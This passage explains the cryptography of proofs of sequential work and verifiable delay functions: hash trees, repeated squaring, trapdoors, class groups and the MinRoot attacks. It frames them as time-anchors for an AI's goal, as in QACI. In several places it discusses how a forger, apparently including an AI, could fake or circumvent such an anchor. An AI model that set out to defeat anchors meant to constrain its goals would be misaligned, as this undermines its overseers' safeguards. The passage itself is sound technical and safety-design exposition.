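The prover needs little memory because, after finishing the left half of any subtree, it can discard every label in that half except the top one. A tree with 2^40 leaves, or about 2.2 trillion steps, needs only 41 labels in memory at a time. However, an honest prover that discarded all the other labels would have to repeat the whole computation to answer the challenges, which would double its time. Keeping the labels in the upper half of the tree's levels takes about 70 megabytes and leaves less than a thousandth of the work to repeat.

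SHA-256 reads a long input in blocks, so a forger could start hashing the early blocks before knowing the later ones. In step 5, for example, ℓ₃ is available well before ℓ₄. Putting the newest label first in the input removes this head start.

### How many challenges a proof needs

Suppose a cheat carries out only a fraction 1 − α of the required successive steps, and the checker issues s random challenges. Each challenge misses the skipped part with a probability of at most 1 − α, so the checker catches the cheat with a probability of at least

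1 − (1 − α)^s

apart from a tiny correction for the chance that the cheat breaks the hash function itself. If the cheat skips a tenth of the work and faces 150 challenges, the chance of escape is 0.9^150, or about 1.4 × 10^−7.

| Share of steps skipped | Chance of escaping 150 challenges | Challenges needed for an escape chance of 2^−128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 8,828 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^−7 | 843 |
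| 20% | 2.9 × 10^−15 | 398 |
| 50% | 7 × 10^−46 | 128 |

One chance in seven million is small if a live checker picks the challenges after receiving the root, because a cheating prover gets only one attempt. But people who were not present must be able to verify an anchor, so the challenges cannot come from a live checker. The usual solution is the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, in which the prover hashes the input and the root and uses the result to select the leaves. Anyone can later repeat the hash to confirm the selection.

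This lets the forger make as many attempts as the hardware allows. The forger skips a tenth of the tree, computes a root and checks the resulting challenges. If any of them lands in the skipped part, the forger changes the last leaf and recomputes the labels between it and the root to get a new root and new challenges. In a tree with 2^40 leaves, each new root takes only 40 hashes. Seven million attempts take about 300 million hashes, not counting those that select the challenges, and all the attempts can run in parallel. The retries therefore add only a few dozen rounds, and 150 challenges offer almost no protection.

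Mahmoody and colleagues prove that switching to hashed challenges multiplies the chance of escape by at most the number of the forger's oracle queries. The chance per attempt must therefore be very small. For α = 0.1, 843 challenges reduce it to 2^−128. Bitcoin miners make about 2^76 attempts to find a block like the one in the Qubes statement. A forger who matched that every ten minutes for a year would make about 2^92 attempts and still have only one chance in about 70 billion of escaping. Quantum forgers call for a larger margin, because the bound that Blocki and colleagues prove for them grows with the square of the number of queries.

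A proof with 843 challenges for a tree of 2^40 leaves is about 1.1 megabytes long. Checking it takes about 35,000 hashes, compared with 2.2 trillion to produce it.

For a computation lasting a year, the proof rules out, for practical purposes, a saving of a tenth or more, so it supports a claim of about 329 days at the prover's speed. It doesn't establish that the prover carried out every step. A prover who skips one step in a thousand saves almost nine hours over the year and passes all 843 challenges about 43% of the time.

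### Extending a proof

A computation that protects an anchor might have to run for years, perhaps on a succession of machines. *Incremental Proofs of Sequential Work* (Döttling, Lai and Malavolta, 2019) describes proofs that a new prover can extend from where the last one stopped. Like Cohen and Pietrzak's, these proofs rely only on hash functions, modeled as random oracles.

Abusalah (2025), in *On Graphs of Incremental Proofs of Sequential Work*, found that trivial schemes could satisfy the earlier definitions of such proofs, so a security proof based on those definitions did not rule out a trivial scheme. Abusalah supplied a stricter definition and showed that all the known constructions meet it, so existing schemes did not need repair.

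### Why one computation has many valid proofs

An honest prover can turn one valid proof into many by changing the last leaf, as the retrying forger does to get new challenges. In the four-leaf tree, the prover replaces ℓ₅ with any other string and recomputes ℓ₆ and ℓ₇, which takes two hashes. This changes the root, and only a challenge to the fourth leaf would reveal the change. In a tree with 2^40 leaves, 843 challenges have less than one chance in a billion of including the altered leaf.

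Zhang points out that the depth-robust construction has the same weakness. Each input has exactly one honest root, because the same hashes always give the same results, but no quick check can distinguish that root from an altered one. A checker who needed to be certain would have to repeat the entire computation.

Cohen and Pietrzak say this is no problem for timestamping, where a second proof for the same document only confirms what the first established. In a blockchain, however, the proof for one block determines the challenge for the next, so a participant could compute many proofs and publish the one that leads to the most favourable challenge.

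Coin tossing by message shows the danger of puzzles with several acceptable solutions. Alice sends Bob a puzzle that takes an hour to solve, and Bob must reply with a random string within a minute. Alice then reveals the solution, which together with Bob's string determines heads or tails. Bob can't bias the result because he has no time to solve the puzzle. But if the puzzle has several acceptable solutions, Alice can prepare a few, wait for Bob's string and reveal whichever makes her win. Mahmoody and colleagues considered using their own proofs of sequential work in this protocol and concluded that it would be insecure.

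A similar problem affects an anchor if the AI's goal refers to the proof itself. If the goal accepts any root with a valid proof, a party that has done the work once could produce more valid anchors with a few dozen hashes each and choose whichever suited it. If the goal requires the honest root, nobody could quickly confirm that a given string was the right one. The danger is smaller when the anchor is a document with the proof attached, because all the altered proofs then support the same document. They could still increase the number of copies that a formula like QACI's has to weigh.

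Cohen and Pietrzak listed unique proofs as an open problem. Zhang tried to build them from hash functions alone, but achieved only approximate uniqueness, and only for ordinary proof of work. In Zhang's scheme, the prover computes many independent labels and outputs a single bit recording whether most of them begin with 0 or 1. Altering a few labels seldom changes the majority. The idea doesn't carry over easily to sequential work, where changing one label also changes the labels that depend on it.

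Verifiable delay functions avoid the problem by separating the unique output, y, from the proof that it is correct. Mahmoody, Smith and Wu define uniqueness in *Can Verifiable Delay Functions be Based on Random Oracles?* to mean that no efficient algorithm can find a convincing proof for a different output on the same input. The proof itself may take many forms, so an anchor that people or programs must recognise exactly should be the output, with the proof kept separate.

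In principle, a plain hash chain can serve as such a function. Its last value is the unique output, and the prover adds a *succinct argument*, a short, general-purpose proof that a computer ran a given program correctly. But Boneh and colleagues reported in 2019 that producing such an argument took more than 100,000 times as much work as the computation. Without massively parallel hardware, an honest prover would have the output long before they could prove it correct, while a forger who needed only the output could stop there. Boneh and colleagues therefore proposed updating the proof as the chain advances, so that it is ready almost as soon as the last link. The honest party still needs many processors working alongside the chain.

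## Verifiable delay functions from repeated squaring

A hash function scrambles its input, so a chain of hashes has no algebraic structure that a checker can use to verify the result. Repeated squaring is also slow, but its results obey the laws of exponents. In 2018 Benjamin Wesolowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak independently used those laws to construct short proofs that someone had performed the required number of squarings. However, the same laws also let anyone who knows a certain secret skip the work.

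### The time-lock puzzle

The slow computation is older than the proofs. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. For example, a bidder could seal a bid until an auction closed, or a diarist could lock a diary for fifty years.

The puzzle's author multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product N. (Cryptographers call such a number an RSA modulus, after the encryption system that uses one.) The author also publishes a number x and a step count t. The solution is

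x^(2^t) mod N

which means squaring x a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. The author adds the solution to the key that unlocks the message, publishes the sum and erases the primes. A reader who finds the solution can subtract it to recover the key.

With N = 253, x = 2 and t = 10, the reader computes

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

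The third squaring gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. After ten squarings the reader has the solution, 71.

The author can take a shortcut by knowing that 253 = 11 × 23. The powers of 2 repeat every 10 steps modulo 11, and 22 steps are enough for them to repeat modulo 23. Modulo 253 they therefore repeat every 110 steps, the least common multiple of 10 and 22. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1024, which has remainder 34 when divided by 110, so the solution is 2^34 modulo 253. Since 2^32 has remainder 81 modulo 253, multiplying by 2^2 gives 81 × 4 = 324, which reduces to 71. Rivest and colleagues reduce the exponent modulo (p − 1)(q − 1), here 220, which gives the same answer.

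The shortcut saves little here, but with a 2,048-bit modulus and 2^40 squarings, the author needs about 3,000 multiplications instead of a trillion. Anyone can factor 253, but no one has a practical way to factor a well-chosen 2,048-bit modulus on an ordinary computer. Rivest and colleagues knew of no obvious way to divide the squarings among many machines without the factors, and described the process as seemingly "intrinsically sequential". Rivest looked back on one such public challenge, LCS35, in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, soon after it was solved.

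The puzzle is not yet useful as public evidence, because only its author can check a solution quickly. Everyone else has to repeat the squarings, and publishing the factors would give everyone the shortcut.

### What a verifiable delay function must do

A verifiable delay function, or VDF, lets everyone check the result. Boneh and colleagues define it as three algorithms:

- *Setup* takes the security parameter λ and the delay t, and publishes the function's parameters.
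- *Eval* takes the parameters and an input x, and returns the output y and a proof π.
- *Verify* takes the parameters, x, y and π, and answers yes or no. Its running time may grow with λ and with the logarithm of t, so doubling the delay adds very little to the check.

The algorithms must meet three conditions. *Correctness* means that Verify accepts everything an honest run of Eval produces. *Soundness* means that an attacker with realistic computing time has at most a negligible chance of finding an input, a wrong output and a proof that Verify accepts. *Sequentiality* means that a forger has at most a negligible chance of winning the sequentiality game described earlier.

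A plain hash chain would be enough if the output didn't have to be fast to check. The proofs of sequential work in the previous section lack only a unique output. The delay also has to stay far below 2^λ steps, because anybody who could compute that many could break the underlying assumptions instead.

To turn repeated squaring into a VDF, Eval first hashes the input to a number modulo N and then squares that number t times. Without the hash, a forger could compute new outputs from ones stored in advance. In the example, ten squarings take 2 to 71 and 3 to 26. A forger who has stored both results can multiply them to find the output for 6, since 71 × 26 = 1,846, which is 75 modulo N, the same result as squaring 6 ten times. Hashing the input removes this simple relation between the outputs for different inputs.

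A *group* is a set whose elements can be combined by an operation that can always be undone, and its *order* is the number of elements in it. The positive numbers below N that share no factor with N form a group under multiplication modulo N. For N = 253, the order is 220. Knowing the order makes the shortcut possible, so both proofs need a group of unknown order.

### Wesolowski's proof

Wesolowski (2020), in *Efficient Verifiable Delay Functions*, gives a proof that consists of a single group element. A prover who claims that y = x^(2^t) goes through these steps with a checker:

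1. The checker sends a large random prime, ℓ.
2. The prover divides 2^t by ℓ to get a quotient q and a remainder r, so 2^t = qℓ + r. The prover sends π = x^q.
3. The checker works out r independently and accepts if π^ℓ × x^r = y.

An honest proof passes because π^ℓ × x^r = x^(qℓ + r) = x^(2^t). The checker can find r quickly because it works only with remainders modulo ℓ. For 2^40 squarings, finding r takes about 40 multiplications.

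In the example, suppose the checker chooses ℓ = 7. Then 1024 = 146 × 7 + 2, so q = 146 and r = 2. The proof is 2^146, which is 31 modulo 253. The checker computes 31^7, which is 81 modulo 253, and multiplies it by 2^2 to get 324. This reduces to 71, which matches the claimed output.

A wrong output equals the true one multiplied by some number w other than 1. To pass the check, a cheat who claims that output must find an ℓ-th root of w, a number u with u^ℓ = w. The cheat cannot pick u first and compute w from it, because the checker picks ℓ only after the cheat has committed to the output. Finding such roots seems to be hard in a group of unknown order.

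The number −1 is an obvious exception, because modulo N it is its own ℓ-th root for every odd ℓ. A cheat can change the output from 71 to −71, which is 182 modulo 253, and the proof from 31 to −31, which is 222. The check still passes because 222^7 × 2^2 equals 182 modulo 253. To prevent this, Wesolowski treats each number and its negative as the same element, so 71 and 182 count as one output.

For a public proof, the prover uses the Fiat–Shamir transformation again and obtains the prime ℓ by hashing x and y. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch show in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation* that drawing ℓ from the first 2^128 primes is secure when a live checker chooses it, but not when a hash does. A cheating prover can prepare a number whose roots are known for 2^64 different primes, then try slightly different false outputs until the hash selects one of those primes.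 This takes about 2^64 attempts, which a well-funded attacker could carry out. Using the first 2^256 primes raises the number of attempts to about 2^128.

### Pietrzak's halving proof

In *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions* (Pietrzak, 2018), the prover sends μ, the value reached after half the squarings. This splits the original claim into two smaller ones, that t/2 squarings lead from x to μ and that another t/2 lead from μ to y. The checker picks a random number r and uses it to merge the two into a single claim, that t/2 squarings lead from x^r × μ to μ^r × y.

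The two then repeat the procedure on the merged claim. Each round halves the number of squarings, until one remains and the checker can do it directly. For 2^40 squarings, this takes 40 rounds.

In the example, μ is the value after five squarings, 81. Suppose the checker picks r = 3. The new starting value is 2^3 × 81 = 648, which leaves 142, and the new end value is 81^3 × 71, which leaves 144. The merged claim is correct:

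142 → 177 → 210 → 78 → 12 → 144

If the prover had claimed 72 instead of 71, the new end value would have been 32, and the merged claim would have been false.

A cheat could try to choose a false μ that makes the errors cancel in the merged claim. Pietrzak proves that this almost never works if p and q are *safe primes*, meaning that (p − 1)/2 and (q − 1)/2 are also prime, and if the calculation stays within a suitable part of the group. Each round then turns a false claim into a true one with probability at most 3/2^λ. Over 40 rounds with λ = 128, the total chance is below 1 in 10^36. When a hash picks the random numbers, each query to the hash gives a cheat a chance of at most 3/2^λ.

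The prover has to include the claimed output in that hash. Pietrzak describes an attack, which Wesolowski pointed out, on a version that omits it. A forger picks μ at random, gets the resulting r from the hash, and then calculates a false output that fits. This takes two chains of t/2 squarings, one from x and one from μ. The forger can run both at the same time, and so could pass the check in about half the required time.

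### Comparing the two proofs

Each proof has its own advantages. The figures below are for a 2,048-bit modulus and 2^40 squarings.

| | Wesolowski | Pietrzak |
|---|---|---|
| Size of proof | 1 group element, 0.25 KB | 40 group elements, 10 KB |
| Work for the checker | 2 short exponentiations | About 80 short exponentiations |
| Extra work for the prover | About 5% of the squarings | About 1/8,000 of the squarings |
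| Basis of soundness | Adaptive root assumption | No unproved assumption with safe primes, low-order assumption in other groups |

If the squarings take a year, computing Wesolowski's proof on one processor takes about 18 more days, compared with about an hour for Pietrzak's. A forger who needs only the output gets this extra time as a head start. Several processors can share the proving, and twenty would cut the 18 days to less than one. Wesolowski also describes a prover who starts proving the earlier part of the chain while the later squarings continue. With two processors and a proof of three group elements plus two small primes, the extra time falls to about an hour.

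Ten kilobytes is still tiny compared with the 1.1-megabyte hash-based proof described earlier, so either proof would be practical to store with an anchor.

Both constructions also largely solve the problem of multiple proofs. Pietrzak chose a part of the group where it is hard to find any proof other than the honest one. Wesolowski shows that his function remains sound if the proof counts as part of the output, again because an alternative proof would require a root that nobody can find. An anchor could therefore include either proof without giving a forger an easy way to make variants.

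In another variation, the prover includes an identifying name in the hash that selects ℓ. Wesolowski calls this *watermarking* and intends it for systems that pay whoever does the computation. Somebody who copies the output would need about as long to make a proof under a different name as to redo the computation. The name does not establish authorship, though, because a forger who does the whole computation could put the honest person's name in the hash.

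Proofs of repeated squaring are also used outside cryptography. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, in which volunteers look for very large primes, uses them to confirm that the volunteers' machines ran the primality tests correctly.

### Who holds the trapdoor

Somebody has to choose the primes behind an RSA modulus, and anyone who keeps them can compute the output of a year-long chain in a fraction of a second. Cryptographers call such a secret a *trapdoor*. Its holder can forge an anchor early. The forged output is correct and its proof is valid, so inspecting them cannot reveal how the forger obtained the output. As Wesolowski explains, when a trapdoor exists, a valid proof shows that either the trapdoor's holder made the output or somebody spent the required time.

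In the earlier example of a ten-day computation on a beacon value from 1 March, a trapdoor holder could have had the finished proof on 1 March instead of 11 March, but no earlier, because the beacon value was not yet known.

The trapdoor also breaks the soundness of Wesolowski's proof. Someone who knows that 253 = 11 × 23 can calculate roots, and can therefore "prove" the false claim that ten squarings of 2 give 72. For ℓ = 7, the false proof is 200, which passes because 200^7 × 2^2 leaves 72 modulo 253. With Pietrzak's proof, if the modulus is a product of safe primes, even someone who knows the primes cannot prove a wrong output, except with a tiny probability. But they can still compute the right output at once.

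Someone could also obtain the trapdoor later by factoring the modulus. If that happens in 2040, a proof that first appears in 2041 is no longer evidence of age, but a proof with a reliable publication record from 2030 still is, because nobody had the factors then.

The simplest *trusted setup* relies on one party to generate the modulus and destroy the primes, but nobody else can confirm that the primes were destroyed. Several parties can instead generate the modulus together so that none of them sees the factors. *Multiparty Generation of an RSA Modulus* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol that is secure against any subset of colluding participants, assuming that factoring is hard and that oblivious transfer, a standard cryptographic building block, works. Pietrzak notes that one honest participant is enough in such a procedure, and that the digital currency Zcash held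 a comparable ceremony to create its public parameters. An outsider must still trust that the participants did not all collude.

A third possibility is to pick an enormous number at random and rely on it having at least two large prime factors that nobody knows. This needs no secret, but the number has to be so large that squaring becomes very slow. Arithmetic on such large numbers also offers more opportunities for speedup with parallel hardware.

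A deliberate trapdoor would meet one need of QACI's signature, because its makers could sign an answer at once while an AI without the factors would have to do every squaring. None of the QACI sources discusses this option. The scheme would again depend on an ordinary secret key that a forger could steal, and the trapdoor would only delay an AI that had enough time to finish the squarings.

### Class groups

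Wesolowski suggests avoiding the trapdoor by using the *class group* of an imaginary quadratic field instead. Its elements can be written as au² + buv + cv² with integer coefficients, and the *discriminant*, b² − 4ac, determines the group. Two expressions represent the same element if replacing u with hu + jv and v with ku + mv turns one into the other, for some integers h, j, k and m with hm − jk = 1.

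For the discriminant −23 there are three elements:

- u² + uv + 6v²
- 2u² + uv + 3v²
- 2u² − uv + 3v²

A rule called composition combines any two elements into another, so a prover can square an element by combining it with itself. Squaring 2u² + uv + 3v² gives 2u² − uv + 3v², and squaring that gives the original element again.

The group's elements are easy to count when the discriminant is −23, but no known method is fast enough for a large random discriminant. Participants can therefore pick a large negative prime at random as the discriminant, and nobody, including them, will know the order of the group it defines. This setup involves no secret that a forger could steal.

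Class groups have had less scrutiny than RSA groups, and they often contain elements that could undermine the proofs. An element has *low order* if multiplying a small number of copies of it together gives 1, the group's identity element. According to standard heuristics, which nobody has fully proved, the number of elements in the group is divisible by 3 for about 44% of discriminants, by 5 for 24% and by 7 for 16%. When one of these primes divides that number, the group has elements of that order, and security depends on nobody being able to find them.

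Some discriminants make it easy to find an element of known order. The mathematician Daniel Shanks showed in 1969 how to write down an element of order n − 2 when the discriminant is −(2^n − 1) and 2^n − 1 is prime. For example, the discriminant −127, where n = 7, gives an element of order 5. Whoever sets up a class group must therefore show that the discriminant was chosen at random and not for a hidden weakness.

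### What the security depends on

The two constructions rest on several assumptions, and a forger gains something different from breaking each one.

The most basic assumption is that nobody can compute the order of the group. A forger who could would get the output immediately. For an RSA modulus, computing the order is as hard as factoring the modulus. Rotem, Segev and Shahaf prove in *Generic-Group Delay Functions Require Hidden-Order Groups* that a delay function using only the group operation cannot impose the delay if the group's order is public. A large quantum computer could find the order with Shor's algorithm, so the assumption holds only against forgers without one.

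The *repeated squaring assumption* also rules out faster methods that don't use the group's order. Wesolowski states it as a game in which an attacker studies the modulus for any polynomial amount of time and prepares a program. The program then receives a random number and tries to output the result of squaring it t times, in less time than t successive squarings take. The assumption is that it succeeds with only negligible probability. If the assumption is false, a forger could obtain a genuine output early without learning the factors.

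Nobody has proved this for all algorithms. In *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring* (2020), Rotem and Segev found it "somewhat unsatisfying" that the delay in such functions came directly from an assumption. They proved a partial result for *generic* algorithms, which can add and multiply numbers modulo N but cannot use how the numbers are written. Any generic algorithm that speeds up repeated squaring can be turned into a method for factoring N, even if the algorithm can prepare in advance and use any polynomial number of processors.

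A real program can read the digits of a number, and this theorem does not cover shortcuts that rely on them. Katz, Loss and Xu (2020) cover some of these programs with their strong algebraic group model, in which an algorithm may read the digits but must show how it built each group element it outputs from earlier ones. Finding any speed-up in this model is again as hard as factoring. van Baarsen and Stevens (2021), in *On Time-Lock Cryptographic Assumptions in Abelian Hidden-Order Groups*, extended the model to a wider family of groups and proved further reductions there, which are relevant to class groups.

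These theorems make a simple algebraic shortcut unlikely unless factoring is easy. They do not rule out a method that uses the numbers' representation in a way the models exclude.

They also count whole squarings without specifying how long each one takes. Multiplying two long numbers involves many smaller multiplications, which a chip can do in parallel before adding the results. Rivest and colleagues already expected some of this parallelism. Pietrzak allows honest provers to use it too, so a forger gains an advantage only with a better circuit.

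Wesolowski and Williams looked for a limit to such gains in *Lower bounds for the depth of modular squaring* (2020). A circuit's depth is the largest number of logic gates that a signal passes through in sequence. They proved that any circuit of two-input gates that correctly squares at least 76% of 2,048-bit inputs has a depth of at least 9. This sets a minimum time for one squaring, however many gates work in parallel. But nine gates is a very short path, so the result doesn't rule out much faster circuits. It also doesn't prove that a million squarings need a million times that depth.

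The remaining assumptions concern soundness. Under the *low-order assumption*, nobody can find an element μ ≠ 1 and an integer d with 1 < d < 2^λ such that μ^d = 1. Under the *adaptive root assumption*, nobody can choose an element w ≠ 1, then receive a random large prime ℓ and find an ℓ-th root of w.

An attacker who knows a low-order element can almost always compute its ℓ-th root, so breaking the low-order assumption also breaks the adaptive root assumption. Nobody has shown the reverse, so Wesolowski's proof may depend on a stronger assumption than Pietrzak's.

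For many RSA moduli, breaking the low-order assumption is at least as hard as factoring. In the example, 45² = 2,025, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 253, so 45 has order 2. The greatest common divisor of 45 − 1 and 253 is 11, one of the secret primes. István András Seres and Péter Burcsi showed that the same calculation reveals the factors from any low-order element other than 1 and −1, provided that p − 1 and q − 1 have no common divisor greater than 2.

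If only the soundness assumptions fail, a forger doesn't necessarily save time. Wesolowski describes an attacker who can solve the adaptive root problem and so prove a false output. This attacker still computes the true output, with all t squarings, and then multiplies it by w, an element whose ℓ-th root they can find. One computation could then support several accepted outputs, so an anchor would no longer be unique, but this attack wouldn't reduce its minimum age. An attacker who could take the ℓ-th root of *any* element could skip the squarings. The check only compares π^ℓ × x^r with y, so this attacker could pick an arbitrary y and solve for π immediately.

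In the known attack on Pietrzak's proof, a cheating prover who has an element of order d succeeds with probability 1/d, or half the time if the order is 2. Block and other researchers showed that running λ copies of the proof in parallel lowers the chance of successful cheating to about 2^(−λ), without assuming that low-order elements are hard to find. With 128 copies, the 10-kilobyte proof grows to about 1.3 megabytes and takes 128 times as much work to make.

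### Sequential functions with succinct proofs

The other way to build a VDF is to keep a function without algebraic shortcuts, such as a hash chain, and attach a succinct argument that the output is correct. But computing the proof may take far longer than computing the chain. In 2019 Boneh and colleagues described a construction in which the proofs and the chain finish at the same time.

Suppose first that proving a stretch of the chain takes exactly as long as computing it. The prover computes half the chain, then starts proving that half while another processor continues the computation. At the three-quarter mark, a third processor starts proving the quarter just completed, and so on, with each stretch half as long as the one before. Every proof finishes when the chain does. For 2^40 links this takes about 40 proofs, and the checker confirms the last link directly.

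When proving is slower, the first stretch must be shorter. If proving takes 100,000 times as long as computing, the first stretch of a year-long chain can last only about five minutes, because its proof takes the rest of the year. The prover then needs about 2.8 million proofs, many of them running in parallel. The construction is practical only if each link takes much less computation to prove.

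Boneh and colleagues therefore look for functions that are slow to compute but quick to check by running them in reverse. Square roots modulo a prime are a classic example. To find a square root of 13 modulo 23, the prover calculates 13^6, which equals 6 modulo 23. The checker squares 6 to get 36, which equals 13 modulo 23. With a large prime, finding the root takes roughly as many successive multiplications as the prime has bits, while checking it still takes one. The succinct argument can cover the short check instead of the long calculation. Boneh and colleagues estimate that functions of this general kind make proving up to 7,000 times more efficient than with a plain hash chain. However, MinRoot, a later candidate based on similar arithmetic, turned out to allow a parallel speed-up.

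This approach needs no group of unknown order, but the succinct argument can introduce a setup secret. Some argument systems generate their public keys from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can make convincing proofs of false statements. A forger could then attach a valid proof to any string without computing any of the chain. The 2024 survey by Boneh and colleagues describes a version by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin that combines MiMC, a hash function designed for easy proving, with an argument called a STARK. STARKs rely on hash functions and public randomness, so their setup creates no secret. A checker with enough time can also recompute the chain and compare the last value, which exposes a forgery even if the forger has a setup secret.

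## Which assumptions have failed, and what cannot be built

Outside the random oracle model, every delay described so far depends on the assumption that a particular computation cannot be divided among machines. Nobody has proved this for any real function, and a proof would settle a major open question in computer science.

A proof that some function is sequential would also prove that two classes of problems, *P* and *NC*, differ. P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the input's length. NC contains those that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a time that grows like a fixed power of the *logarithm* of that length. Adding a list of numbers is in NC, because processors can add pairs of numbers at the same time. Everything in NC is also in P, but nobody knows whether P contains anything more. If the two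 classes were equal, enough processors could drastically shorten any computation of polynomial length, including a hash chain. Leurent, Mennink and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of MinRoot*, consider an unconditional proof of sequentiality too ambitious because it "would require breakthroughs in computational complexity".

Even a proof that P and NC differ would not make a delay function safe. It would show that some problem resists parallel speedup on its hardest inputs, whereas a delay function has to resist it on almost every random input. The proof would also not rule out a parallel method that cuts t steps to the square root of t, which would turn a trillion steps into a million and ruin any delay.

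Confidence in a sequential function therefore has to come from failed attempts to break it, and several recent candidates did not survive such attempts.

### MinRoot

The blockchain Ethereum needs public random numbers to choose who proposes its next blocks. Its current method combines values from 32 participants in turn, and the last one can bias the result slightly by trying several values. A slow function would prevent this, because the last participant could not compute the result in time to choose a value. *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* (Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues at the Ethereum Foundation) explains that the foundation first planned to use repeated squaring with an RSA modulus. The company ZenGo audited the procedure for jointly generating the modulus and found an attack on it. The foundation then switched to MinRoot, which needs no secret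 primes.

*MinRoot* (Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari, 2022) presents its function as a strict improvement on two earlier candidates, VeeDo and Sloth++, and offers bounties for research into attacks. Each round takes two numbers, u and v, modulo a prime slightly larger than 2^254. It replaces u with the fifth root of u + v, and v with the old u plus the round number. Finding the root takes about 254 successive squarings, but checking it takes three multiplications. On a chip built by the company Supranational, a round takes 230 nanoseconds, so the usual 2^40 rounds would take just under three days.

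The designers claimed that a forger with up to 2^128 processors and a similarly enormous amount of preparation could not finish more than twice as fast as an honest user. In April 2023 the Ethereum Foundation invited a group of researchers to examine the function for three days, and they refuted the claim.

They found a way to compute each root in parallel. The fifth root of a product is the product of the fifth roots, so a machine with a large table of stored roots can assemble new ones, while many processors search at once for a suitable way to split the number. Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions*, estimate the gains for a 256-bit prime:

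| Processors | Table entries | Speed-up | Time for a three-day computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^25 (34 million) | 2^40 | 3.7 times | 19 hours |
| 2^29 (540 million) | 2^40 | 20 times | 3.5 hours |
| 2^54.5 (25 quadrillion) | None | 42 times | 1.7 hours |

These estimates ignore the time signals take to travel between processors. At 20 times the normal speed, a round would last about 12 nanoseconds, in which light travels three and a half metres. All 540 million processors would have to fit within roughly that distance. At one watt each, they would use about a third of the output of the world's largest nuclear reactor. Biryukov and colleagues, who assume that wattage, say it is unclear whether anyone could build such a machine. The attack still refutes the designers' claim, which allowed for far more processors.

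VeeDo and Sloth++ rely on the same assumption about roots. VeeDo is more vulnerable because it uses a 128-bit prime, for which the attack needs only about 8,000 (2^13) processors. The largest graphics chips have more cores than that, and Biryukov and colleagues think the attack might be practical at this size.

Larger primes make the attack much harder. With a 2,048-bit prime, even the version that uses the fewest processors would need about 2^85. But Biryukov and colleagues caution that better attacks may exist, because hardly anyone has studied the subject. The basic idea behind their attack came from a 1988 paper by Leonard Adleman and Kireeti Kompella.

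The workshop also found that a forger who can choose MinRoot's input can pick a final value and run the function backwards to find the input that leads to it. In a version with cube roots, each backward step takes about 1/128 of the time of a forward step, so three days of work shrinks to about half an hour on a single machine. This would defeat an anchor whose input the forger could choose freely, though it doesn't break the usual definition, in which the input is random. Hashing a document to produce the input prevents the attack, because the forger would then have to find a document with the right hash.

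Repeated squaring is not entirely safe from parallel speed-ups either. Leurent and colleagues describe a way to raise a 256-bit number to the 32nd power in the time of four successive squarings instead of the usual five. It needs about 2,000 processors, and the estimate again leaves out communication time. The method does not require a prime modulus, so a similar speed-up may be possible with an RSA modulus. If the full speed-up carried over, a proof of a year's squaring would establish a minimum age of only about 292 days. A commenter on the Ethereum statement noted that the cryptographer Dan Bernstein had argued at least four years earlier that related arithmetic would speed up all VDF designs.

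Herold and colleagues accept that the attack refuted their assumption. A larger prime might stop this attack, but they consider the episode evidence of "our lack of understanding of what attacks to look for". The designers had tested MinRoot against attacks on hash functions and encryption, but resistance to those attacks does not imply that a function is slow. Cryptographers had also largely ignored using huge numbers of processors for a small gain in speed, because it usually wastes hardware. The foundation put its plans on hold and does not recommend using VDFs within Ethereum.

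### A lattice-based assumption

MinRoot failed at a particular size, and a similar function might still work with a larger prime. Chris Peikert and Yi Tang attacked a different assumption in 2023, which larger parameters could not fix.

Lattice cryptography uses problems about regularly spaced points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Russell Lai and Giulio Malavolta built a proof of sequential work from one such problem. They assumed that finding a solution for a chain of T steps takes parallel time roughly proportional to T. Peikert and Tang showed how to find one in parallel time that grows with the logarithm of T, so doubling the chain adds very little to the forger's time. They also broke a slightly altered version of the proof.

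The attack does not make lattice problems easy in general. Showing that a problem takes an infeasible amount of total work does not show how fast a parallel computer can run a chain of easier steps, so decades of research into the hardness of lattice problems gave little support to this newer assumption about time.

Abram, Roy and Simkin cite both attacks in *Time-Based Cryptography From Weaker Assumptions* as evidence that new assumptions in this field "tend not to stand the test of time". Much of time-based cryptography still relies on the older assumption that repeated squaring is sequential, which Cai and other researchers proposed in 1993.

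### Why a random oracle is not enough for a VDF

Cryptographers could avoid these algebraic assumptions if they could build a VDF from a hash function alone, as they can with proofs of sequential work. *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model* (Guan, Riazanov and Yuan, 2025) proves that this is impossible when the hash function is modeled as a random oracle. If the output is unique and quick to check, an attacker can find it in few rounds of queries to the oracle.

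The idea comes from comparing how many bits somebody must read to find an answer with how many they must reveal to prove it. Suppose 100 bits form a ten-by-ten grid, and the question is whether every row contains a 1. Somebody who knows the grid can prove a "yes" by revealing one 1 from each row, or a "no" by revealing a row of zeros. Either proof takes ten bits, but somebody who doesn't know the grid may have to read all 100 to find the answer.

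The number of bits that a proof may need is the *certificate complexity*, C, which is 10 for the grid. The number that the best search may have to read is the *query complexity*, D, which is 100. For every yes-or-no question about a string of bits,

D ≤ C²

Any proof of "yes" must conflict with any proof of "no" in at least one bit, because otherwise some string would have both answers. In the grid, a proof of "yes" picks one 1 from each row, so it conflicts with any row of zeros, which is a proof of "no". A searcher can therefore pick any proof of "yes" that fits the bits read so far and read every bit in it. If the true answer is "no", each attempt reveals at least one new bit of the proof of "no". That proof has at most C bits, so C attempts, each reading at most C bits, are enough to settle the question.

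Guan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to VDFs by treating the oracle's answers as the string. Computing the output then corresponds to the search, and the checker's queries correspond to the proof. If the checker makes s queries, an attacker can find the output with roughly s² queries. If the checker makes 1,000, the attacker needs about a million, even if the honest computation takes a trillion.

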